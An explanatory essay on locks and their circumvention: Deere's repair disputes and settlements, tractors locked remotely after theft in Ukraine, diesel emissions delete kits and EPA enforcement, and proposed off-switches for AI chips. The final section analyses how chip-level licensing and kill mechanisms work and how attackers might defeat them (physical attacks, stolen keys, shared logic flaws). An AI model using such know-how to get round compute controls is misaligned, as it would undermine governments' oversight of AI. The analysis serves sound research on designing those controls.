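The FTC evidently did not think the memorandum had solved the problem. On 15 January 2025, the FTC, Illinois and Minnesota sued Deere, and three more states joined the suit the next month. Khan (2025), in *Statement of Chair Lina M. Khan*, accused Deere of raising farmers' costs and depriving them of timely repairs. Deere called the claims baseless. Raza (2026), in *John Deere owners will get the right to repair their own equipment*, reports that Deere also argued it could not monopolise repair services because it did not directly provide any. Dealers are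 separate businesses, but Deere decided who received the software needed to compete with them.

On 8 July 2026 the two sides agreed to settle, and Deere admitted no wrongdoing. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) would require Deere for ten years to offer owners and independent mechanics repair tools equivalent to those its dealers have. Owners and mechanics could then pair new parts, reinstall Deere's software, clear fault codes and reset electronic locks that prevent a repair. Deere would also have to tell its dealers not to retaliate against customers who do their own repairs.

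The order leaves some gaps. Deere does not have to share a new tool until more than half of its US dealer locations have it, so some dealers could have an advantage for a while. Deere also needs approval from one engine supplier before it can share certain functions for the few models that use that company's engines. Deere had until 31 December 2026 to provide some of the remaining tools, including a way to reprogram machines without an internet connection. The National Agricultural Law Center notes that a separate lawsuit over Deere's construction and forestry machines is ongoing.

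The order also defines the necessary tools as those that return a machine to its factory specifications. It does not give farmers a right to modify their tractors, and Deere keeps its rights in the software. This arrangement resembles Microsoft's decision to give hobbyists a developer mode while keeping the lock against copied games. If the order works, farmers who only want to repair their machines will no longer have a reason to use the same illicit software as people who want to alter an engine.

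The settlement needed a judge's approval, and the FTC's case page still listed the case as pending after the July filing. Deere agreed to comply in the meantime. Ferguson (2026), the FTC's chairman, had voted against the lawsuit as a commissioner because he thought it disrupted negotiations that could have helped farmers sooner. Some repair advocates welcomed the settlement but questioned why the government had not gone to trial, according to *Deere Settlement Is a Win for the Right to Repair* (Lipton, 2026).

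The farmers' own 2022 class action led to the $99 million agreement in April 2026, which contains a similar ten-year promise about repair tools. The judge gave it preliminary approval on 18 May, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. Lawyers may take up to $45 million in fees and $6 million in expenses. That would leave $48 million before administrative costs, or $240 each if 200,000 people claimed equal shares. Actual payments will depend on how many hours of dealer labour each farmer paid for. Farm Action objects that the formula ignores the price of parts, although farmers who stay in the settlement give up their claims over parts too.

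The payments were still in dispute in early December. Jared Wilson, a Missouri farmer, had examined the records of 13 farms and reported missing invoices, duplicates and repairs assigned to people who had already sold the machine. He asked the court to suspend the deadlines. *Farmer Seeks Delay in John Deere Settlement Deadlines* (Martin, 2026) reports that the court scheduled a hearing for 4 December. Unless the court changes the date, farmers have until 31 December to claim.

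Deere began selling a fuller repair program, Operations Center PRO Service, before it settled either case. A *Wired* article that Tsai quotes in September 2026 says that about a thousand people used the program each day after a year on sale, and describes this as a small number. The daily figure may understate how many owners use the program, because people need a repair tool only occasionally. If 200,000 owners each used it on two days a year, it would have about 1,100 users on an average day. But the *Wired* article also suggests that many customers had never heard of it.

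### Tractors disabled in Ukraine

In spring 2022 Russian troops took farm machinery from a John Deere dealership in Melitopol, a Ukrainian city under Russian occupation. In May CNN reported that they had taken 27 machines worth nearly $5 million and moved some of them more than 700 miles to Chechnya. The thieves could not start the harvesters because someone had locked them remotely.

This is some of the best evidence that a manufacturer's remote shutdown can work against people who physically hold the machine. The thieves had the harvesters, plenty of time and no reason to fear a Ukrainian court, but the lock made the machines useless to them, at least at first.

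CNN's account came from a Ukrainian businessman it did not name, and it does not establish exactly how the lock worked or whether the thieves had done anything to keep the machines from receiving a signal. A harvester that stops only when it receives a command will keep running if someone disconnects its radio before the command arrives. One that needs regular permission to run would stop anyway, but it might also strand an honest farmer who lost the connection.

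The businessman also said the thieves seemed to have found consultants in Russia who were trying to bypass the protection, and the thieves could still make money by selling the machines for parts. Nobody has publicly established whether the consultants succeeded. The lock held for at least several weeks against a small group that had not expected it. An organisation that planned to seize hundreds of these machines could have studied one beforehand or obtained a copy of the dealers' software.

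The writer Cory Doctorow, a critic of Deere's repair policies, warned that if Deere or a dealer can remotely disable a stolen harvester, someone who breaks into their systems might be able to disable the harvesters of farmers who paid for them.

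## Diesel emissions controls and delete kits

The farmers who fought Deere mostly wanted their machines back in factory condition, but many diesel truck owners pay workshops to remove the pollution controls and change the engine's software so that the truck keeps running without them. Mechanics call this "deleting" a truck, and the parts and software make up a delete kit. The Clean Air Act, the main US law on air pollution, forbids making, selling or installing these kits. In 2020 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which enforces the act, estimated that owners had deleted more than half a million pickups in about ten years.

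### What the controls do

A diesel engine produces soot, and its heat makes nitrogen and oxygen from the air combine into nitrogen oxides (NOx), which contribute to smog. Both pollutants harm the lungs, and modern diesel trucks have several devices to reduce them.

Exhaust gas recirculation feeds some of the exhaust back into the engine. This gas contains little oxygen, so the fuel burns at a lower temperature and forms less NOx. A particulate filter in the exhaust pipe traps soot. As the filter fills up, the engine uses extra fuel to heat the exhaust and burn the soot away.

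Most new trucks since 2010 also have a catalyst that works with urea. The truck sprays diesel exhaust fluid, a mixture of urea and water, into the hot exhaust, where the urea turns into ammonia. The ammonia then reacts with NOx on the catalyst's surface to form nitrogen and water. The driver has to keep a separate tank filled with the fluid.

These devices work very well. According to EPA's *Tampered Diesel Pickup Trucks* (2020), a modern diesel pickup emits 0.2 grams of NOx per mile, about a fiftieth of what was normal in the 1980s. When the agency tested pickups with all the controls removed or disabled, they emitted 30 to 300 times as much NOx and 15 to 40 times as much soot and other particles, depending on how the testers drove them.

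The engine computer controls these devices and checks them with sensors that measure, for example, the fluid's level and quality and the contents of the exhaust. If a reading falls outside the expected range, the computer stores a fault code and turns on a warning light.

### How a fault slows the truck

A driver can ignore the warning light for low diesel exhaust fluid, because the truck pulls just as well without the fluid. Manufacturers therefore added a derate, an automatic cut in engine power or speed when the emissions system detects a fault. The EPA calls this an "inducement" because it is meant to induce the driver to refill the tank or repair the system.

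Until recently, the derate could slow a heavy truck to 5 miles per hour after only four hours with a fault, according to Trucks, Parts, Service's *EPA announces end to 5-mph DEF derates for new and existing trucks*. At that speed, a driver 100 miles from a workshop would need 20 hours to reach it.

The computer relies entirely on its sensors, so a failed sensor can trigger a derate even if the truck has enough fluid and its emissions are normal (EPA, 2026). In 2021 a sensor error caused failures in every brand of vehicle and engine and led to an industry-wide recall, according to an EPA fact sheet (2025).

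A derate is supposed to make neglect more expensive than compliance. False alarms weaken that incentive, because an owner who always buys the fluid can suffer the same penalty as one who never does. Suppose a sensor fails and puts a self-employed trucker, who clears $600 a day, out of work for three days. The trucker loses $1,800 in income and pays $1,700 for towing and repairs, or $3,500 in all. If the trucker expects two such failures while owning the truck, they would cost $7,000, so a $4,000 delete would be cheaper even for someone with no wish to pollute. If the sensors were perfectly reliable, the same trucker would save nothing on derates by deleting the truck. Spurious halts could give the operators of AI chips a similar motive to defeat an off-switch.

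### Fuel, power and repair bills

Some owners would want a delete even if the sensors never failed. The EPA's 2020 study lists better fuel economy, more power and customisation as motives, along with avoiding the cost and time of maintenance. Manufacturers have to balance power and fuel economy against pollution when they set up an engine, so an owner who doesn't care about pollution can often get more power and use less fuel.

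Fuel savings matter much more to a haulage business than to most pickup owners. If a delete cut fuel use by 5%, a heavy truck that covers 100,000 miles a year at 6.25 miles per gallon would save 800 gallons, worth $3,200 at $4 a gallon. A pickup that covers 15,000 miles at 15 miles per gallon would save 50 gallons, or $200. The 5% is an assumption, and real savings depend on the engine and how its owner uses it.

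Deletes are also attractive on older trucks because replacing a filter or catalyst may cost a large part of what the truck is worth. Guillén (2026) reports in *Trump issues Clean Air Act pardons for diesel mechanics* that many convicted mechanics say they were helping customers who could not afford to fix their emissions systems. Some also made a great deal of money from deletes. A company owned by Barry Pierce of Idaho took in $14 million in 2018 and part of 2019.

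### How delete kits defeat the lock

An owner who only removed the filter or catalyst would get fault codes and probably a derate. The kit therefore includes a "delete tune", which replaces the engine computer's original software. The same computer detects missing parts and imposes the derate, so with the tune installed, the truck runs without its emissions equipment and has no derate, fault codes or warning light.

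Manufacturers had relied on engine computers to keep running the approved software, but many companies found ways past whatever checks those computers made on new software. The EPA identified 57 lines of delete tunes from 32 companies. Other companies made the hardware, such as the empty pipes that replace a filter, and online dealers and local workshops sold and fitted the parts.

Buyers didn't need an expert nearby. Guillén describes two Michigan brothers who pleaded guilty to charges over engine software they altered remotely between 2015 and 2018. The Justice Department said this work made up 70% of one brother's business.

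Companies that sold delete tunes used locks of their own to protect their sales. A buyer typically had to supply the truck's identification number, and the tune would then work only on that truck. These restrictions later helped the EPA count the trucks whose emissions controls had been deleted, because it could treat each tune sold as one truck.

The first bypass has no single date because manufacturers sold many different engines over the period. But the EPA estimated that about half of the deleted pickups were at most three years old when their owners altered them, so usable kits must have reached many models within about three years of the trucks' sale.

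### The EPA's November 2020 study

State officials had often asked the EPA how common deletes were. Its Air Enforcement Division answered by analyzing evidence from about five years of the agency's civil investigations, including inspections, interviews, emissions tests and sales records from 26 companies. The study covers only heavy pickups (8,500 to 14,000 pounds when fully loaded) that owners deleted after 2009 and before 2020.

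The records listed sales of 352,109 delete tunes for these pickups. Some of the figures came from distributors, who had handled only some of the sales, so the division assumed that a distributor's records covered 25%, 50% or 75% of a product's sales, depending on how many other sellers offered it. At 50% coverage, for example, it counted 1,000 recorded sales as 2,000 deleted trucks. These adjustments raised the total to 557,478.

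About 3.8 million heavy diesel pickups from model year 2003 or later were on US roads in 2016. The division's total equals about 15% of them, or 10% of heavy diesel pickups of all ages. The recorded sales alone would equal 9% and 6%, respectively.

The study estimates that the deleted trucks will emit an extra 570,423 tons of NOx and 5,407 tons of particles over the rest of their working lives. That averages slightly more than one ton of NOx and about 19 pounds of particles for each of the 557,478 trucks. The amounts differ greatly between older and newer trucks, as the following table shows. All of these trucks also had exhaust gas recirculation. Totals are slightly off because of rounding.

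| Main exhaust treatment when new | Model years | Deleted trucks | Extra NOx (tons) | Extra NOx per truck (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter or NOx catalyst | 2003–2006 | 72,904 | 16,770 | 0.23 |
| Particulate filter | 2008–2010 | 129,555 | 65,114 | 0.50 |
| Filter and a NOx catalyst that needs no urea | 2007–2012 | 150,954 | 159,001 | 1.05 |
| Filter and urea-based catalyst | 2010 onward | 204,066 | 329,539 | 1.61 |
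| All deleted trucks | 2003 onward | 557,478 | 570,423 | 1.02 |

An extra ton of NOx per truck is plausible. In one of the EPA's test cycles, trucks with deleted emissions controls emitted eight to ten grams of NOx per mile, compared with 0.2 grams for a modern pickup with working controls. At a difference of about nine grams per mile, a truck would emit an extra ton in roughly 100,000 miles.

The newest trucks have the most effective emissions controls, so deleting those controls adds the most pollution. According to the study, the total effect on NOx is equivalent to adding more than nine million untampered diesel pickups to the road.

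### Why the 15% is not a national rate

The EPA says it has no national estimate of how many vehicles owners have tampered with. It counted only the products its investigators found while looking for illegal sales, and they did not sample trucks at random. Many sellers operate online, and some leave sales out of their records.

For heavy pickups, the figure is still best read as a minimum. The division had no sales data for 12 of the 57 product lines, so it left them out. It also left out trucks on which the owner had changed the software but kept the hardware, even though the software change alone can triple NOx emissions. The study did not cover larger trucks, lighter pickups, farm machinery, motorcycles, or anything owners did after 2019.

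Other parts of the method could have inflated the count. Some buyers may never have installed the tune, and some may have bought tunes from two companies for the same truck. The estimated sales, 37% of the total, depend on rough guesses about the distributors' coverage. The percentages also compare a decade of deletes with the trucks registered in one year, although some of the deleted trucks had probably been scrapped by then and others were not yet on the road. The 352,109 recorded sales are therefore a more reliable minimum than 557,478. Even at the lower number, owners would have defeated the lock on roughly one in eleven of the newer heavy pickups.

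### What the study suggests about motives

Derates over diesel exhaust fluid can't explain most of these deletes, because only 204,066 of the trucks (37%) had a urea-based catalyst. The other 63% didn't use the fluid, so they couldn't run out of it or have a faulty fluid sensor. Their owners may have had trouble with clogged filters or other parts, or may have wanted more power.

Repair bills are also a less likely explanation for many early deletes because of the trucks' age. About half were three years old or less, when worn-out parts are less common and a warranty may still cover some repairs. However, the EPA had to estimate age from the range of models each tune fitted, and some emissions parts fail early.

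Cold weather may have played a part. Ruskin (2026), in *Trump pardons Wasilla mechanic who removed anti-pollution devices from diesel pickups*, reports that Senator Dan Sullivan of Alaska says the devices don't work in cold climates. The study's estimates by state give this some support. An estimated 25.6% of newer heavy diesel pickups in North Dakota and 18% in Alaska had their emissions controls deleted, compared with 15.1% in Florida. But the rate was 15.9% in Minnesota, which also has very cold winters. If cold were the main cause, the gap between Minnesota and Florida would probably be much bigger.

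### Small penalties for large sellers

The EPA mainly pursued companies that made and sold the kits, since a single seller could supply thousands of trucks. From fiscal year 2020 to 2023, it completed 172 civil cases with penalties totaling $55.5 million, or about $323,000 per case, according to the agency's *National Enforcement and Compliance Initiative*. It also completed 17 criminal cases, in which courts imposed a combined 54 months in prison.

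Xtreme Diesel Performance (XDP), a New Jersey company, made or sold at least 27,000 illegal devices between January 2015 and May 2017. EPA's *Xtreme Diesel Performance, LLC, Clean Air Act Settlement* (2021) set a penalty of $1,125,000, about $42 per device. The agency says it set this amount because the company could not afford more, and it allowed XDP to pay in three instalments over about two years.

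Deviant Race Parts, a company in Hayden, Idaho, made and sold at least 34,915 illegal products between January 2016 and May 2018. It paid $40,000, or about $1.15 per product. At the time of the EPA's 2020 study, the law allowed a civil penalty of up to $4,819 per device, which would have come to a maximum of about $168 million for Deviant's sales.

Deviant's penalty was also limited by what it could pay. The EPA (2020) said it had reduced the penalties in its settlements with Deviant and two other companies so that each could stay in business. The $1.15 therefore reflects Deviant's finances, not how serious the agency thought each sale was. Deviant had the same owners and premises as Alligator Diesel Performance, which paid a $90,000 penalty over 31,543 products in the same set of settlements. Together the two companies paid about $1.96 per product.

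The reductions make sense once a company is in financial trouble, because the government can't collect money the company doesn't have. But smaller penalties are much less effective as a deterrent. If Deviant had made a profit of only $20 on each product, it would have earned about $700,000 from the illegal sales, more than 17 times its penalty. A seller who knew this could expect to profit even after getting caught.

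The settlements did force the companies to give up the products. XDP had to stop selling at least 263 of them, destroy its stock, and deny warranty claims and technical support. The EPA estimated that this would prevent about 11,000 illegal sales a year. Customers could still buy from other sellers, and the settlement did not restore the trucks they had already altered.

The EPA had also obtained a harsher result against Matt Geouge of North Carolina, who sold more than 14,000 devices and continued after the agency warned him in 2015. He received a year in prison and a $1.3 million civil penalty, about $93 per device, and was ordered to repay $1.2 million to the tax authorities.

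### What changed in 2025 and 2026

In August 2025 the EPA issued guidance that asked manufacturers to soften the derates in existing vehicles through software updates. It had already required new road trucks from model year 2027 to avoid sudden power loss when they run out of fluid. For heavy trucks, Trucks, Parts, Service gives the new schedule as follows:

- After 650 miles or 10 hours with a fault, the engine loses 15% of its torque (turning force).
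- After 4,200 miles or 80 hours, it loses 30%.
- After 8,400 miles or 160 hours, the truck slows to 25 miles per hour.

Under the old schedule, a trucker who drives ten hours a day would have been limited to 5 miles per hour on the first day. Under the new one, the same trucker has 16 working days before the 25-mile-per-hour limit. Drivers benefit only once their trucks get the new software. Lockridge (2026) reports in *DTNA Software Update Gives Truckers More Time Before DEF Derates Take Effect* that Daimler began updating about 330,000 trucks in February 2026 and would continue throughout the year.

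The EPA said manufacturers could allow up to 100 hours for farm equipment, according to the University of California's UC Rice Blog. That would cover ten days of harvest at ten hours a day. The EPA also issued guidance supporting farmers' right to repair their own equipment. The Clean Air Act already let people disable an emissions control temporarily if a repair required it and the control worked again afterwards. Concern about emissions was therefore a weak reason to withhold repair tools, including the tools at issue in the dispute over Deere's locks.

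In February 2026 the EPA asked manufacturers for data on failures in their diesel exhaust fluid systems, and 11 of the 14 had replied by late March (Cannon, 2026, *EPA strikes DEF sensor requirement, seeks to end derates over fluid quality*). The agency preliminarily concluded that failed sensors caused a significant number of warranty claims and derates, as quoted in CDLLife's *EPA removes DEF sensor requirement in move to save truckers and farmers*. On 27 March it dropped the requirement for fluid sensors and let manufacturers instead monitor the truck's actual emissions and how well the catalyst was working. The EPA puts the savings for farmers and truckers at more than $13 billion a year in *Trump Administration Announces Latest Action to Address Diesel Exhaust Fluid* (2026), but the agency was promoting the policy.

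In July the EPA went further and proposed removing these derates altogether (Guthrie 2026, *EPA unveils proposal to save truckers $12B, eliminate DEF deratements entirely*). The rule was still not final on 16 November (Clark 2026, *What fleets need to know about EPA’s proposed 2027 NOx rule changes*).

CBS News' *Justice Dept. kills cases cracking down on auto emissions cheating* reports that on 21 January 2026 the Justice Department told prosecutors to bring no new criminal cases over defeat devices, such as delete kits, and to drop those already under way. Todd Blanche, the deputy attorney general, argued that the Clean Air Act allowed only civil penalties for such tampering. Dealership Guy's *DOJ pulls back on criminal cases tied to emissions defeat devices* (2026) notes that federal prosecutors and EPA lawyers had previously concluded otherwise. The kits remain illegal, and the government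 can still bring civil cases.

The decision reversed a policy that had expanded during President Trump's first term. National Law Review's *DOJ Curbs Criminal Prosecutions for Motor Vehicle Tampering* (2026) says criminal cases increased in those years, and the EPA made delete kits a national enforcement priority in 2020. Trump has since blamed the prosecutions on the Biden administration.

Trump had already pardoned Troy Lake, a mechanic from Cheyenne, Wyoming, who spent months in prison for disabling emissions controls on commercial trucks. Cowboy State Daily's *Department Of Justice Halts Federal Diesel 'Delete' Prosecutions* (2026) credits Lake's case with bringing complaints about the controls to national attention. Other people with convictions then began to lobby for pardons, according to Guillén's *Meet the Clean Air Act pardon crusaders* (2026).

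Trump pardoned nine more people on 3 July, including Geouge and Aaron Rudolf, whose business had been linked to more than 250,000 devices. Rudolf and his company faced $7 million in civil penalties and $3 million in criminal fines, a total of about $40 per device. In March a court had ended the company's probation and cancelled its unpaid criminal fines, according to its law firm, Sidley (2026).

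In October Trump pardoned two owners of Alaska auto shops on stage at a rally (CBS News, *Trump pardons 2 auto workers on stage during rally in Alaska*, 2026). On 3 December he pardoned nine more people for Clean Air Act violations (Newsday, *Trump signs 63 pardons and commutations*, 2026). That brings the total number of people pardoned, including Lake, to at least 21.

### Do softer derates remove the motive or reward defiance?

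When the EPA wrote its rules for 2027 trucks in 2022, it argued that gentler derates would reduce tampering. According to the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking, the agency expected earlier warnings to encourage maintenance and spare drivers some frustration, making them less likely to disable the whole system.

This is a good argument where false alarms are the problem. With 160 hours before the severe limit, the trucker in the earlier example could finish the job, order a sensor and have it fitted on a day off. He would still pay for the repair but would avoid losing most of the $1,800 in income. Measuring actual emissions could prevent some false alarms, if the sensors for this are more reliable than the ones they replace.

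Abolishing the derate would also remove the penalty for drivers who really have run out of fluid. They could stop buying it and keep driving without a delete kit. The number of deleted trucks might then fall while pollution increased.

The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) and seven other environmental groups made a similar objection in August 2026. Their *Comments on Proposed Rule, Amendments and Nonconformance Penalties* (NRDC, 2026) estimates that if 2% of heavy vehicles ran without fluid, total NOx emissions from heavy vehicles between 2027 and 2055 would rise by as much as 38%. If 20% did, the increase could reach 372%.

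Both upper figures imply that a vehicle without fluid emits about 20 times as much NOx as the average vehicle would otherwise emit. At 2%, for example, the extra pollution is 0.02 × 19, or 38% of the expected total. The groups chose 2% and 20% as scenarios, and nobody yet knows how many drivers would stop buying fluid. But even in the 2% case, the groups estimate between 16,200 and 37,300 premature deaths.

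Under softer derates, owners who want more power or better fuel economy still have a reason to delete their trucks' emissions controls. The government's retreat from prosecution also makes delete kits less risky to sell.

The changes to derates help every owner, including those who obeyed the law and put up with false alarms, so they are hard to describe as a reward for breaking it. The EPA also had evidence of faulty sensors that was independent of anything the delete sellers did. The pardons, however, help only people who broke the law. A workshop that refused to remove emissions controls may have lost customers for years to competitors that did, and pardoning those competitors does not make up for that loss. Sellers in other trades may also conclude that if enough customers resent a lock, the government will eventually forgive those who removed it.

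Daimler's updates could help test whether severe derates were a major motive for deletes. If they were, owners should delete emissions controls from updated trucks less often than from similar trucks still waiting for the new software. Comparing national totals before and after 2025 would be less useful, because the derates softened at almost the same time as the threat of prison disappeared.

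## Proposed off-switches for AI chips

Companies train and run AI models on specialised processors, such as Nvidia's H100, and a large data centre holds many thousands of them. Some researchers want each chip to contain an off-switch that its operator cannot disable. The switch could make smuggled or stolen chips useless and let governments halt AI work that turned out to be dangerous. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a leading laboratory discovering that a typical way of developing AI produces power-seeking systems that can make biological weapons. Several proposals describe the switches in detail, but no working prototype has appeared in public.

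### Why designers prefer a dead-man switch

A kill signal would be the simplest off-switch, but it has to reach the chip. An operator who expects one can keep the chips off the internet and shield them from radio signals, and the authority sending the signal may not know which building they are in. Petrie concludes that there is no reliable way to send an "off" message to such chips.

A chip with a dead-man switch needs permission to keep running, so an operator who blocks every message also blocks that permission. Trains have long used the same idea, with brakes that come on if the driver lets go of a handle.

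A dead-man switch can't distinguish a hostile operator from an honest one with a broken connection, much as a truck's derate can't distinguish an empty tank from a failed sensor. It also takes time to work. If each permission lasts a week and operators may hold two spares to cover outages, a chip that has just started a new week can run for three more weeks after the authority decides to stop it. Daily permissions with no spares would stop it within a day, but a failure of the authority's own servers would then shut down every honest customer just as quickly.

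### Offline licensing with existing security features

In January 2024 two American research organisations, RAND and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), published reports on building controls into AI chips. The United States had restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022 but had little means of checking where the chips went after they were sold. Both reports discussed offline licensing, in which each digital licence lets a chip do a fixed amount of work. It is "offline" because the licence is a small file that an operator can carry to a chip with no internet connection.

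In RAND's version, the performance of a chip without a valid licence drops to 1% of normal. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that RAND compared this to Intel On Demand, a commercial product that controls access to features of Intel's processors.

Later that year, James Petrie turned the idea into a specific design in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024). He looked for the simplest version that existing chips could run after a firmware update. A regulator uses a private key to sign each licence, which specifies one chip, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's work. Petrie's sample licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last about 7.7 days on a chip running at an assumed 1.5 billion cycles a second.

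The chip would use its licences as follows:

1. When it starts up, it verifies its firmware and then looks in its memory for a licence.
2. It checks that the regulator's signature is genuine, that the licence names this chip, that the licence number is higher than any it has used before, and that the allowance is a reasonable amount.
3. If no licence passes, the chip asks for one and refuses to compute.
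4. If a licence passes, the chip permanently records its number, adds the allowance to a meter and works normally.
5. The meter counts down with each clock cycle. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence.

Powering down the chip erases its remaining usage allowance. To preserve the allowance, the chip would need memory that it could rewrite but the operator could not.

The design depends on signed firmware, protection against reinstalling older firmware, and memory that an outsider can't easily change. Nvidia's public documentation suggests that the H100 has all of these. It does not cover how much of the protected memory is free, and Petrie guesses that only tens or hundreds of bits may be unused. If recording each licence used up one bit, each licence would have to last about 18 days for 100 bits to cover five years. Longer licences would be less trouble for operators, but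 the authority would have to wait longer for a chip to stop.

Petrie expected the firmware to be simpler than Nvidia's mining limiter, because the chip would not have to identify the kind of program it was running. He estimated three months for a proof of concept, six months for a more robust version, and at least a year before chips could start using it. New chips could ship with the firmware installed. For chips already sold, a government could order owners to update, or make the update a condition of favourable treatment for future purchases, but operators who planned to break the rules would have the most reason to refuse.

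Petrie concedes that without new hardware, the design is vulnerable to physical attack, but argues that such attacks might require expensive equipment and be hard to carry out reliably on thousands of chips. He also accepts that tampering with the usage meter is hard to prevent in general, though a chip with several meters could compare their readings and cancel the remaining allowance if they disagreed. He recommends that outside researchers test the design, since chipmakers may care more about keeping costs low and avoiding disruption to customers than about security.

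The firmware version was meant as a first step. Regulators could start issuing licences while chipmakers worked on better-protected hardware, and the licences themselves would not have to change.

### Thousands of switches in one chip

The firmware design has a single place where the chip decides whether to run, so one successful attack there defeats the lock. In his 2025 paper, Petrie instead spreads thousands of small circuits, which he calls security blocks, through each chip. Every block makes its own decision:

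1. When the chip powers on, the block's allowance is zero.
2. The block generates a random number that it will use only once, known as a nonce. The chip passes this number to the authority, probably through the operator.
3. If the authority approves, it signs a licence for that exact number and returns it.
4. The block checks the signature. If it is valid, the block increases its allowance.
5. The allowance falls by one with each operation that the block lets through. At zero, the block stops letting operations through.

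Each block also does a small part of the chip's ordinary work, which might be adding numbers, or sending data left or right depending on the first digit of its address. If the block stops, the chip's calculations come out wrong, so an operator can't ignore it. Petrie would place the security circuitry next to the circuitry it controls, so anyone altering one would risk damaging the other.

The one-time number removes the memory problem in the 2024 design. An old licence contains an old number and fails the check, so the block does not need a permanent record of the licences it has used. The block also holds only the public key, so it contains no secret to steal.

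Each block is small because it does little. The signature check needs about 9,000 logic gates at four transistors each, or 36,000 transistors, and the random number generator needs about 70. Petrie rounds the total to 40,000, so ten thousand blocks would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

A block could wrongly accept an old licence if it ever generated the same number twice. Petrie's numbers are 128 bits long, so there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities. To estimate how many licences an attacker might have collected, he assumes 1,000 blocks in each of a million chips, with two licences per block per day for five years:

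1,000 × 1,000,000 × 2 × 365 × 5 = 3.65 trillion

The paper gives the result as 36 trillion, which would be about right for 10,000 blocks per chip. The error does not affect the conclusion, because the chance that a new number matches an old licence is about one in 10²⁵ with the paper's figure and about one in 10²⁶ with the corrected one.

### Does redundancy make the lock stronger?

Computer security usually favours the attacker, who has to succeed only once. Petrie argues that his design reverses this, because an attacker would have to get past every block (elsewhere in the paper he says a majority) without breaking the chip. If an attack worked on any given block 99.9% of the time, and its failures were independent, it would get past all 10,000 blocks on only about one chip in 22,000.

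But the blocks may not fail independently. If they all have the same design, an attacker could use a single error in the signature check to defeat all 10,000. They would also all accept a licence signed with a stolen key. Redundancy is therefore a much better defence against physical attacks, which an attacker must repeat on each block, than against mistakes in the logic or leaks of the authority's key.

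Petrie proposes that each chip contain several kinds of block. One kind would replace the random number with the block's identity and a counter, in case the random number generator is faulty. It would need about 2,000 bits of permanent memory to handle daily licences for five years. Another would use secret keys, because future quantum computers might break the public-key method.

Another kind would use no cryptography. The factory would give each of these blocks 10,000 secret bits and give the authority a copy. Each licence request would ask for 50 of the bits, chosen at random. After 100 licences, an operator who had kept every licence would know at most half the secret bits. A new request would then include about 25 unknown bits, which have 2²⁵ (about 34 million) possible values. At one guess per second, trying them all would take just over a year for a single block.

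The main attacker Petrie considers is a secret, non-government project that aims to unlock at least 10,000 chips, with a budget of perhaps $1 billion, or up to $100,000 per chip. A harder case, which he calls the "ambitious" threat model, is a state that has the chips and openly tries to unlock them. The state might also have helped to design or manufacture the chips, and its agencies might know of unpublished cryptographic weaknesses. To detect hidden changes, Petrie suggests auditing the design and taking apart a sample of finished chips.

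Petrie lists several practical obstacles. Chipmakers would have to cooperate, and adding thousands of circuits would complicate the layout of an already complex chip. A faulty block could stop an honest customer's work. The blocks would also have to send their random numbers out of the data centre. Petrie estimates this at about 10 kilobytes per chip, but at 16 bytes per number, that is closer to the output of 1,000 blocks than of 10,000, which would produce 160 kilobytes. Random numbers look just like encrypted data, so the owner of an isolated data centre might reasonably worry that a chip was leaking information.

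### A single guarded processor

Petrie and three co-authors have also proposed flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG. In this design, a separate "guarantee processor" sits with the AI chip inside a tamper-proof enclosure and monitors all instructions and data entering or leaving the chip. If sensors detect an intrusion, the system erases its secrets and can permanently disable the chip by blowing tiny fuses.

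Because the guarantee processor has access to everything the AI chip receives, it could do more than turn the chip on and off. According to Ansari, it could reliably count the calculations used to train a model and help a company prove which data it had used. It could also require a licence that several governments had approved.

An enclosure around one processor is easier to strengthen than thousands of blocks spread across a chip, but the guarantee processor is a single point of failure. It might also slow the AI chip down, since all data would have to pass through it, and nobody has published an estimate of the slowdown. The FlexHEG proposal recommends building the processor from an open design, such as OpenTitan or Caliptra, so that outsiders can check it. Open designs still contain mistakes, and Caliptra's core firmware has 34 known security bugs.

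The designers say they are confident that "some variant of this proposal is technically feasible", but they add that early versions may have to compromise on security. They expect that reaching a high standard of physical security could take several years.

Ansari compares both designs with a cheaper option, adapting the H100's existing performance counters. Nvidia built these to help find faults, and they record calculations, memory use and power consumption. Because firmware can access them, Ansari considers this the weakest option against a determined attacker. Ansari suggests using the counters for domestic regulation, where operators are cooperative, and a guarded processor for checking international agreements. This combination leaves out Petrie's security blocks, although Ansari considers their redundancy a strength.

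### Ansari's assessment of readiness

Ansari, a computer engineer at the University of Chester, argues that most writing on hardware controls for AI comes from policy researchers who don't examine whether engineers could build the controls. Ansari's April 2026 assessment covers 20 mechanisms: seven for monitoring how people use chips, six for verifying their claims, and seven for enforcing rules. Ansari rated each on a four-point scale based on published research, taking the more cautious view where sources disagreed.

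| Mechanism | Rating |
|---|---|
| Cloud companies refusing service to a customer | Currently deployable |
| Inspectors visiting data centres | Currently deployable |
| Software that estimates a chip's location | Near-term |
| Off-switches built into the chip | Requires research and development |
| Proof of compliance from a guarded processor | Requires research and development |
| Remote disabling of chips | Requires research and development; politically speculative |
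| Several parties jointly approving a training run | Speculative |

"Near-term" means the mechanism needs engineering work but no basic research. "Requires research and development" means it is technically plausible but has no working prototype. The mechanisms that would help most with an international treaty are generally the least mature.

CNAS estimated that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop hardware controls, and another four years to get them into enough chips. If a company began in January 2027, its first chips with the controls would appear between mid-2028 and early 2031, and wide use would follow between mid-2032 and early 2035. Ansari warns that this may be too slow. Hardware controls are practical partly because only a few companies make the most advanced chips, and that may change.

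Ansari also divides potential attackers into commercial companies, well-resourced groups outside government, and states. No chip is likely to resist a state indefinitely, so Ansari argues that hardware for AI governance should aim to reveal tampering instead of making it impossible. This approach is modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which keeps accounts of nuclear material and checks them with inspections, cameras and environmental samples.

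Suppose a country declares 10,000 AI chips and has secretly altered 100 of them. If alterations always leave a visible trace, inspectors who examine 300 randomly chosen chips have about a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip. The country might decide that the risk of exposure outweighs the benefit, even if its engineers can defeat the lock.

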